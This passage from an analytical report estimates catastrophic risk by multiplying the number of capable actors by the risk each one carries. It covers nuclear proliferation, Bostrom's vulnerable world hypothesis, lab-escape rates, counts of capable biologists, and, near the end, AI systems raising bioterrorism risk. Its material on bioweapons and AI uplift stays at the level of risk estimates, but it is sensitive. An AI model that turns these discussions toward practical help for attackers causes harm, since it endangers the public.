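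States also adapt to the chance of detection. Allison and Herzog describe three strategies. A state can build up civilian technology while putting off the decision to make a weapon, pursue a weapon in secret, or race for one openly. Good detection makes secrecy less attractive, so cautious states tend to stay within the law and keep the option of building a weapon later. That slows the spread of weapons, but it doesn't reduce the number of actors able to build them and may increase that number.

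The regime can survive these failures because a state that acquires a bomb has not yet caused a catastrophe. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea may now have around 60 warheads. That is a serious failure of nonproliferation, but other states can still try to deter North Korea from using them. Few states are capable of building a bomb, and in most cases construction is visible for years, so inspectors get several chances to notice a programme and governments get time to respond. Hatz (2025) found in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that researchers who want similar controls on AI look for a comparable bottleneck in advanced chips.

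SIPRI nevertheless describes the nonproliferation regime as weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and in May the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. Several European governments have also shown interest in sharing French or British nuclear weapons.

### Would more nuclear states make the world safer?

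So far, a higher N has simply meant more danger. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz and Sagan debate whether this is true of states with nuclear weapons. Waltz argues that "more may be better", because nuclear weapons make war so costly that leaders avoid it. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of the debate, says he expects nuclear weapons to make weak states especially cautious, and thinks even Iraq would have behaved more carefully with the bomb than without it. If deterrence failed, he expects that a few warheads would frighten both sides into stopping.

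In terms of the basic relation, Waltz thinks that per-actor risk falls as the number of nuclear states grows. If the number rose from nine to Kennedy's worst case of 25, each state would have to become 64% less dangerous to keep the total risk of nuclear war the same. Waltz can reply that the total should also include the conventional wars that nuclear weapons prevent, and that preventing them might justify a somewhat higher risk of nuclear war.

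The political scientist Scott Sagan answers that "more will be worse". According to an abstract on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, pessimists argue that even if leaders are rational, the military organisations and civilian bureaucracies that control the weapons have accidents and make mistakes that no leader would choose. Bostrom cites evidence that supports this. For part of the Cold War, the United States apparently delegated launch authority several ranks down the chain of command. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases", the devices for authorising a launch. So although only nine states have nuclear weapons, many more than nine people may be able to start a nuclear war.

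The historical record doesn't settle the argument. Added together, the nuclear states have had the bomb for about 500 years since 1945 without using it in war. If each state had a 0.6% chance of using it in any one year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no use over that period. At that rate, nine states would have a 5% chance of nuclear use every year and 25 states a 14% chance. The record is also consistent with a risk a hundred times smaller. Bostrom reports that Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, whereas Waltz and others think the risk has always been very low.

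Recent events don't clearly favour either side. During a brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI, and both states then took steps to avoid escalation. Waltz could point to their restraint, and Sagan to India's attack on another nuclear state's bases.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. The joke fairly describes the basic relation, in which one failure is enough. It somewhat overstates the case against Waltz, because a single nuclear explosion would kill a great many people without destroying civilization. But his argument requires leaders who have something to lose and whom others can identify and punish, so it would be very hard to apply to private individuals.

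### Easy nukes

Bostrom asks what would have happened if private individuals could have built nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that Szilard also realises that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery could be arranged to cause a nuclear explosion.

Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the researchers who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. One of them might publish the secret because he thought the ban was wrong, much as *The Progressive* published the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Even if no American talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

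The government could then try to remove the ingredients. It might ban glass production and seize batteries, but broken glass would still be everywhere, and few societies could do without metal. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant police raids, with anyone caught with forbidden materials executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

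The energy in a bomb doesn't require it to be expensive. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a kiloton of explosive would cost about $50,000. One large American warhead cost even less, around $8,000 per kiloton including development. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money, mainly because fissile material is so hard to make, which nobody knew in 1933.

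Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features of the present world:

- States can't watch their populations closely enough to reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes.
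- The world has no reliable way of solving global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have very diverse motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

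Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization. "Very easy nukes", where anyone can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, clearly qualify. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could instead make a disease that kills billions after a single release, which he calls "moderately easy bio-doom", he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. Groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have already wanted both nuclear and biological weapons.

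### How many successes a catastrophe needs

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Killing 15% of humanity means killing about 1.2 billion people, roughly the population of 300 cities of four million people each. Suppose everyone in the residual makes one attempt, and every attempt succeeds unless the regime stops it. If the work takes a team of five, and only one in a hundred of these people manages to join a team, there are 16 teams. Where one success is enough to kill 15% of humanity, suppose society tolerates a 1% chance of it.

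| Technology | Attempts | Successes needed for devastation | Attempts the regime may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | 8,000 | 300 | about 1 in 27 |
| Moderately easy nukes | 16 | 300 | all of them |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | 16 | 1 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Bio-doom that one person can cause | 8,000 | 1 | 1 in 800,000 |

For easy nukes, the regime has to stop about 96% of attempts. At exactly that level, luck would determine whether more than 300 cities were destroyed. Because good and bad luck largely even out over thousands of attempts, stopping just under 97% reduces the chance of reaching 300 to about 1%.

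This standard is lenient, since it counts the loss of 250 cities as a success. A government that wanted to lose no more than about ten cities would need to stop 99.9% of attempts. To keep the chance of losing any city to 1%, it could miss only one attempt in 800,000, the same limit as for a disease that one person could release.

Most attempts at something difficult fail, but this doesn't reduce the risk enough. Suppose each of the 16 teams in moderately easy bio-doom had only a 10% chance of making the disease work. Without a regime, the chance that at least one team succeeds would still be 81%, and a regime could miss only one team in 160. Requiring five people instead of one helps far more, because it reduces 8,000 attempts to 16. The figure of one in a hundred is a guess, but people who want to end civilization presumably find it hard to recruit others openly.

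### Why halving the number of attackers helps so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. This estimate is based on uncertainty about how many attackers a catastrophe would need, and simple arithmetic reproduces it.

Suppose the residual is 10,000 people and the number needed is equally likely to lie in each of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten): 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. Halving the residual to 5,000 saves civilization only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the chance of this is about 0.3 divided by 4, or 7.5%. The chance would be about 10% if the range were three orders of magnitude and 5% if it were six.

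The same reasoning applies to a regime's coverage. Stopping 90% of attempts removes one order of magnitude out of four, and so only about a quarter of the risk. Stopping 99% removes about half, and stopping 99.9% about three-quarters. When thousands of people are trying, ordinary coverage mostly reduces the number of attempts that would destroy civilization, rather than the chance that at least one would. The short formula from the basic relation, in which 90% coverage removes 90% of the risk, doesn't hold here because it assumes the risk is already small.

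### When a few states have strong reasons to strike

Even a small number of actors can be dangerous. Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability is a technology that gives powerful actors both the ability to devastate civilization and a strong incentive to do it. His example is a hypothetical Cold War in which striking first would have been safe.

By the mid-1960s, each superpower could be fairly sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, largely because submarines carrying nuclear missiles were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. In that world, the side that struck first would have survived, or might at least have thought it would. Each side would have had reason to attack simply because it feared that the other was about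 to.

If nine states could strike and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk that year would be less than one in 100,000. If fear raised each state's chance to 5% a year, the total would be 37%. With only two states, it would still be almost 10%. Watching individual citizens would do little to reduce this risk, because the danger comes from governments. Bostrom thinks reducing it takes effective global governance, such as an authority that orders all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspects every country.

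Changing motives is more promising here than with the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom suggests that the danger would largely disappear if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Persuading two governments is difficult, but easier than persuading all 8,000 unidentified people. Yet the superpowers lived with the fear of annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom thinks this makes it risky to assume that states will cooperate in time once a greater danger becomes obvious.

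Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities in which nobody wants to destroy anything. In Type-2b, very many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons, as with a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, careful people use a technology that has a hidden danger. The Castle Bravo hydrogen-bomb test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. If the atmosphere had been able to burn and a similar mistake had led them to conclude otherwise, one well-meaning project would have been enough to end life on Earth.

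### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks the only general protection against a Type-1 vulnerability with no scarce ingredient is policing that stops attacks while people are still preparing them. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag that captures pictures and sound, which software analyses for details such as hand movements and nearby objects. If the software finds something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own.

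At $140 a person, the system would cost around $1.1 trillion a year, though Bostrom thinks it might save money by preventing ordinary crime. He doesn't estimate what share of attempts it would miss, which matters more than the cost. A system that missed one in a thousand would let through about eight of the 8,000 attempts. That would mean eight destroyed cities if the weapons were easy nukes, and the almost certain loss of civilization if the weapon were a disease that one person could release.

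He also considers locking people up in advance. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent people, or one in 10,000 of the world's population. No known method of predicting violence is close to that accurate. A test that caught 99% of plotters and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people would leave 80 plotters free and flag 80 million innocent people.

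The choice is harder because a government can't build such a system in the few days between a dangerous discovery and its first use. Bostrom therefore suggests that states could develop it early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for any later government that wanted it. As a partial safeguard, using the system might require permission from several independent bodies.

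Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of surveillance and global governance, partly because they are already well known. He later lists some of them: despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, people might become afraid to say or do anything unusual, and a world government controlled by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not judge whether the protection would be worth these risks, so his argument explains what it would take to survive a Type-1 technology but leaves open whether anyone should build such a system now.

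### Replies to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 Overcoming Bias post about a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson objects to leaving aside the downsides of stronger government. He argues that if Bostrom looks for new advantages in an imagined future, someone should look equally hard for new disadvantages. He also warns that "bad cases make bad law", since an unlikely extreme scenario that favours more government is hard to weigh against one that favours less. Suppose a surveillance system had a 1% chance each year of leading to permanent tyranny, and a Type-1 technology had a 0.5% chance each year of appearing. Anyone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would be better off without the system.

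Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and has yet to see data showing such a trend. He quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who found that the deadliness of weapons rose very fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg also found that nuclear weapons were about as deadly per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. One reader replied that the price doesn't matter to someone who steals the weapon.

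These observations fit the real history of nuclear weapons, where the cost of fissile material kept the most destructive weapons in the hands of states. They are weaker evidence about future inventions, because a single exception could cause a catastrophe. Nielsen considers the related argument that if there were an easy way to cause a catastrophe, one would already have happened by chance. He answers that people who understand a subject don't search at random, so they can find in years what might not arise by chance in billions of years. He imagines, for example, a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, but once they knew enough chemistry, any of them could start one that burned everything.

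Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the opposite view, that it is extremely unlikely any technology will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and now doubts that people should pursue basic science openly and aggressively forever. He would like to find a replacement that keeps most of the benefits of a liberal society, but hasn't settled on one.

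The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size. He thinks totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. A novel is poor evidence, but if Ćirković is right, harsh surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. If it doubled the residual, a regime to stop the release of a disease that one person could spread could miss at most one attempt in 1.6 million. Ćirković proposes fighting totalitarianism to shrink the residual, but Bostrom argues that even halving it would remove little of the risk.

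Ćirković's second proposal is to map technologies before anyone builds them. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour, but Ćirković thinks that researchers could map many technologies and so learn which ones to avoid. But a good map would also be useful to the residual. Bostrom notes that studying risks can increase them by spreading dangerous information, and Nielsen fears that in some cases merely naming a dangerous technology could be almost enough to bring it about.

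Early warning would be most valuable while a dangerous technology still required rare skills or equipment. Bostrom expects this period could last several years, during which perhaps only biologists in one type of laboratory could use the technology. Closer screening of the people who work there could then reduce the risk considerably, because N would include only them.

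## Pathogen laboratories and biologists

Researchers have done more in biology than in any other field to count capable actors and multiply that number by the risk each one carries. Some have counted laboratories that study dangerous viruses, because a worker there might carry an infection home. Others have counted the people who could make such a virus and release it deliberately. In both cases, experts disagree far more about how dangerous each actor is than about how many there are.

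### How often viruses escape

Much of the debate about accidents concerns bird flu. The H5N1 strain seldom infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections have died. In 2012 research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported altered bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might let bird flu cause a pandemic, so that health officials could watch for them in nature. Critics feared that the altered viruses would themselves cause a pandemic.

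In *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester estimate how often a laboratory worker leaves the building with an infection caught at work that nobody has noticed or reported. American records show four such infections between 2004 and 2010 in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. An average of 292 laboratories were registered to handle dangerous agents in those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. The true rate for level 3 laboratories is probably higher, since the 292 include laboratories at other levels.

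Klotz and Sylvester assumed that ten laboratories would work on these viruses for ten years. The chance of at least one escape is then 1 − 0.998^100, or 18%. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at 1 to 30%, depending on how contagious the virus is and whether the worker's contacts go into quarantine. The chance of a pandemic over the ten years is therefore 0.2 to 5%.

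Their worst case, 27%, uses a yearly escape rate of 2.4%. That rate comes from the US government's first risk assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years. The same government department later lowered the 50-year chance to 0.11%, which cut the yearly rate by a factor of about a thousand. A committee of the National Research Council objected that the new figure rested on overly optimistic assumptions about human error.

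### One escape in a million years

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, starts from the same American records. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he puts the rate for virus work below one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then lowers that rate for each precaution in his own laboratory.

| Step | Multiply by | Infections per person per year |
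|---|---|---|
| American record, viruses only | | below 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 0.1 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccinated staff | 0.35 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after a suspected exposure | 0.2 | 1 in 10 million |

Ten people have access to the laboratory, so he expects less than one infection in a million years. He also thinks an infected worker would be much less likely to pass the virus on than the 5 to 60% estimated earlier. He divides that range by 100 because vaccinated and treated people shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by two because the virus has adapted to ferrets. He calculates that an infection would spread to somebody else less than once in 33 billion years.

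Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, object to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. They argue that seeing no viral infections in n years does not show that the rate is below 1 in n, because by a standard statistical rule it could be as high as 3 in n. They add that n should count only the years spent on virus work at level 3. They call the factor of 10 for safer equipment arbitrary and find no data behind the factor of 100 for quarantine. They also think Fouchier counts some precautions twice, since many of the workers in the American records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

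They point instead to laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where workers caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3. That is about a 1% chance of infection per worker for each year of full-time work, roughly 100,000 times Fouchier's figure for one person.

Multiplying the precautions' effects together also assumes that they fail independently. If a worker doesn't notice an exposure, nobody gives her antiviral drugs or quarantines her, so one oversight defeats two precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention three accidents at the American Centers for Disease Control in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Good cabinets and vaccinated staff in the laboratory that sends the material do little to protect people in the laboratory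 that receives it.

Human error is common enough to make this a serious objection. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, Klotz (2019) blames human error for 67% of 128 incidents reported to the National Institutes of Health and 79% of 749 reported to the federal programme that oversees dangerous agents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a similar share, 69%, for 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021.

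Fouchier answers that a decade of experiments on how flu spreads between ferrets had produced no recorded infections. This record is reassuring, but it is also consistent with the higher estimate. If fourteen laboratories had each worked for ten years with a yearly escape rate of 0.2%, there would still have been a 76% chance of no escapes. In a reply to Klotz, Fouchier (2015) adds that Dutch and American inspectors have audited his laboratory in depth. It may well be much safer than average. But if there is even a 1% chance that he has overlooked something and his laboratory is no safer than the American average, the expected escape rate is about one in 50,000 years. That is twenty times his figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong.

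Pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. People in the wider community fell ill in 56 of them, and 29 caused deaths. The list includes the flu that spread around the world in 1977, which closely resembled strains from about 1950 and mostly caused mild illness in people under 21. Dhawan and colleagues attribute it to a laboratory, whereas Fouchier says nobody knows what happened. If Dhawan and colleagues are right, laboratory work has already started one worldwide outbreak, though under the looser precautions of the 1970s.

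### Does the number of laboratories matter?

*Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) compares three escape rates for one laboratory and for 30, each working for ten years. The middle rate is Klotz's own guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices.

| Yearly escape rate per laboratory | One laboratory | 30 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (American records) | 2% | 45% |
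| 0.02% (ten times safer) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Increasing the number of laboratories from one to 30 multiplies the risk by up to 30, while using the American rate instead of Fouchier's multiplies it by about 1,500 to 2,000.

The number of laboratories changes slowly. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counted 38 laboratories at level 4, the highest biosafety level, in 2010 and 2011. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives 51 for 2023, with another 18 planned or under construction. Only 14 laboratories were making bird flu more contagious among mammals in 2017. If all 1,362 level-3 laboratories that existed in the United States in 2008 had taken up the same work, the number doing it would have risen about a hundredfold. Estimates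 of escape rates differ by a much larger factor.

The disagreement is even larger for pandemics than for escapes. *Gain-of-Function Research* compares Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years with Lipsitch and Inglesby's earlier estimate of a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory each year. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

The controls needed therefore depend almost entirely on which risk estimate one accepts. Klotz later estimated that the 14 laboratories together had a 2.5% chance of starting a pandemic within five years, or about 0.5% a year. If society tolerated a risk of 0.1% a year, a regime would have to stop 80% of these pandemics, or 90% if the number of laboratories doubled. On Fouchier's figures, the world could have 33 million such laboratories before it needed any regime. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from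 a detailed American risk assessment and estimates a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8% a year, including deliberate misuse. At the low end of that range no regime is needed, and at the high end a regime would have to stop about 88% of pandemics.

Even a very small risk can be unacceptable if enough people might die. Klotz combines Fouchier's escape rate for 30 laboratories with a 10% chance that an escape leads to a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it does. The expected toll is 4,200 deaths over ten years, or 14 a year for each laboratory, and he argues that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people. But he leaves out Fouchier's estimate of onward spread. With the highest figure from that estimate, the expected toll for all 30 laboratories is about one death in ten years.

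Some measures, such as routinely testing laboratory workers, would reduce the risk whoever is right. High-security laboratories do not normally test healthy staff. Cohen and colleagues simulated what would happen if one of 20 laboratory workers, in a surrounding community of 980 people, caught a virus like the original Covid-19 strain. Without routine testing, the infection grew to 50 or more cases 42% of the time. Testing workers once a week cut that chance by 29 to 52%, and testing five times a week cut it by 55 to 71%, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly infected people isolated. Even the largest reduction falls short of the 80% coverage needed under Klotz's estimate, but combining it with half as many laboratories would reduce the risk by about 85%. The simulation assumed that tests never give false positives, which are one of laboratory managers' concerns.

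### How long a civilization with many capable biologists would last

At most a few thousand laboratories could cause a pandemic by accident, but many more people might be able to cause one on purpose. In Sotos's formula, a civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E·y), where E is the number of actors (N in this report) and P is the risk per actor (a in this report).

The median survival time is the number of years after which this probability has fallen to one half. Taking logarithms gives

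E · y · ln(1 − P) = ln(½) ≈ −0.7

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the minus signs cancel and

y ≈ 0.7 / (E · P)

Doubling either the number of capable people or the danger from each one halves the median survival time.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found 585,004 articles with about 1.56 million different author names. Around 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles, and he uses this count as a rough measure of how many people could use a dangerous genetic technique if someone discovered one.

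*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the formula to the 180,000. If each had a one-in-a-million chance every year of creating a plague that ended civilization, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. There would be a 16% chance of such a plague in any one year and a 1% chance within the first three weeks. To hold the yearly risk to 0.1%, a regime would need 99.4% coverage, missing no more than one attempt in 180. If all 1.56 million authors were capable, the median survival time would fall to about five months, and the regime would need 99.94% coverage.

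With 3,000 capable people, the median is 231 years if their number never grows. Under Sotos's formula for a growing number, the median falls to about 86 years if the number rises by 2% a year. If it doubled every year, the median would be about seven years, roughly twice as long as if there had been 180,000 such people from the start.

Sotos presents these figures as illustrations and concedes that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms. His 2018 paper considers 10,000 capable people, each posing a one-in-ten-million risk per year. Their combined risk is 0.1% a year, so the same standard would require no regime.

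### Why another model gives 8,000 years

Cooper (2013) argues in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that civilizations destroy themselves with engineered diseases soon after they become capable of spaceflight, which would explain why astronomers have found no others. According to Sotos, Cooper's model has ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of releasing a disease each year. That makes about 1,000 releases a year, yet the population lasts 8,000 years on average.

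It lasts that long because Cooper uses a very different definition of the end, stopping the model only when fewer than 4,000 people remain. Each disease kills about half the population on average, so reaching that point from ten billion takes about 21 halvings. If would-be attackers die at the same rate as everyone else, attacks also become rarer as the population falls. A population of ten million would suffer about one release a year, and a population of 100,000 about one a century. The survivors, whose numbers grow by 2% a year, would then have time to recover between attacks.

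So for most of the 8,000 years, humanity would probably consist of a few hundred thousand survivors of a collapsed civilization. If the first release ended civilization, as Sotos assumes, Cooper's numbers would give a median survival time of about six hours. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15% of humanity, and a typical first release would kill more than that.

### Testing the assumptions

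Being named on five papers does not show that someone could make a virus, let alone one that could end civilization. Some authors contribute statistics or patient samples, while a skilled technician may never publish. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the number of capable people more directly. He judges that 20% of about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory, as could 1% of 20 million people with science or engineering degrees and 0.1% of 200 million others. After allowing for those whom the authorities would stop, he estimates a total of about 89,000 people, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000.

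Righetti's estimate is about half of Sotos's, which is surprisingly close given how differently they reached their figures. But Righetti counts people who could make a virus able to cause an epidemic, and presumably far fewer could end civilization.

In Sotos's model, every release ends civilization. Righetti estimates that a capable attacker's virus would have about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill around 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to ten million. Covid-19 killed about four million people in its first 18 months without ending civilization. If only one release in five caused an epidemic, Sotos's figure of 3.8 years would rise to 19. If only one in a hundred of those epidemics ended civilization, it would rise to about 1,900 years.

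Sotos makes a reasonable argument against the hope that medicine will keep up. To stop a new disease, people must detect it, develop a remedy, test it, produce perhaps billions of doses and distribute them, all before the disease has spread widely. Defenders have to be ready for every possible disease, because an attacker needs to find only one that defeats this process.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally dangerous, but Sotos shows that it can also handle the differences between real people. Someone 100 times as dangerous as the average counts as 100 people, provided that nobody's yearly probability exceeds about 10%. If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance, the median is 231 years. Raising one biologist's chance to 10% would reduce it to about six.

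He adds that his survival times are the best case for any given average P, because variation between people can only shorten them. This is true if the average is known. If the average is uncertain, people's risks are partly correlated, so survival is more likely than the mean estimate suggests, but the necessary coverage hardly changes.

### What past attempts reveal

Three cases from the 1990s and early 2000s give some idea of who tries to use biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming. It had thousands of members, some with scientific training, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. From 1990 it repeatedly released what it believed were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, because the group's scientists had used harmless material or failed to make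 it dangerous. The group had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

Al-Qaeda started a biological programme in Afghanistan around 1999. It recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and later a Malaysian with an American biology degree, but as far as investigators could establish, it never obtained a deadly strain of anthrax. The American invasion in 2001 ended the work.

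The sender of the anthrax letters of 2001 succeeded where these groups failed, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that he was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had spent decades studying anthrax at an American army laboratory and who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one trained person with access to a good laboratory achieved more than a wealthy organisation. But the sender seems to have wanted far fewer deaths, since he wrote in the letters what they contained, and anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person.

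So the groups that wanted mass death lacked the skill to cause it, and the one skilled person apparently had no such aim. With only three cases, this may be partly luck, but it also has a plausible explanation. Learning to work with dangerous microbes takes years of steady effort alongside colleagues, which probably discourages many of the people who would want to misuse them. An organisation with political aims also has a reason to avoid a contagious disease, which would kill its own supporters.

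We can learn little about P from these cases. Suppose 30,000 trained biologists had been able to attack over the past 25 years, a total of 750,000 person-years. One attack in that time suggests a yearly chance per person of about one in 750,000, close to Sotos's one in a million. But a single event is compatible with anything from about one in 135,000 to one in 30 million. And there is no public record of a biologist releasing a virus to start a pandemic. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier, no cases in 750,000 person-years shows only that the chance is probably below one in 250,000. The record is therefore consistent with both Sotos's figure and one a thousand times lower.

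### How AI could bring the willing and the able together

AI could supply the skill that these groups lacked. To estimate how much this would raise the risk, Righetti imagines future AI systems that coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack without being caught. In his scenario, a controlled trial finds that such a system enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

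| Estimate | Capable people | Yearly chance per person | Yearly risk | Coverage needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotos, 2021 (end of civilization) | 180,000 | 1 in 1 million | 16% | 99.4% |
| Righetti, without such AI (epidemic) | 89,000 | 1 in 59 million | 0.15% | 33% |
| Righetti, with such AI (epidemic) | 981,000 | 1 in 93 million | 1.05% | about 90% |

The chance per person in Righetti's two rows is his yearly risk divided by his number of capable people. It is far below Sotos's, even though an epidemic is a much smaller disaster than the end of civilization. Righetti has already allowed for attackers whom the authorities would stop, so the last column shows what additional controls would have to achieve.

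In Righetti's scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the total risk rises only sevenfold, because he thinks the average newcomer is less likely to try than someone with a biology doctorate. He puts the yearly chance of attempting to make a virus at 0.3 in a million for people with biology doctorates, compared with 0.03 in a million for other science graduates and 0.01 in a million for everyone else. He expects AI to double the last two figures.

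This also changes who the attackers would probably be. On his central figures, people with biology doctorates account for about half of the attempts by anyone able to make a virus without AI, and about a tenth with it. Screening laboratory staff, which Bostrom recommends for a technology that only specialists can use, would miss about nine attempts in ten. Controls would have to apply to things any attacker needs, such as made-to-order DNA, or to the AI systems themselves.

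It is unclear whether AI can do this. Righetti describes rapid improvement on biology tests and quotes a 2025 warning from OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Other experts call such fears speculative. AI systems have become much more capable since Righetti wrote, so the 2025 tests probably understate current systems' knowledge of biology. But a high score on a written test doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the work by hand, so Righetti defines his scenario by what people achieve in a trial.

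His numbers are also very uncertain. For the scenario with AI, he gives a range of 0.15 to about 13% a year, so the required coverage could be anywhere from a third to over 99%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed his work and made their own estimates. Their median was an increase from 0.1 to 0.6%, a little lower than his. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they had all just read his report, though they were free to reject his assumptions.

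Sotos argues that people should worry more about specialised software that helps humans design diseases than about a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at almost everything. If 3,000 people can already end civilization, adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one of them shortens civilization's median survival time of 231 years by only 28 days. Software that raises the number of capable people to 30,000 shortens it to 23 years.

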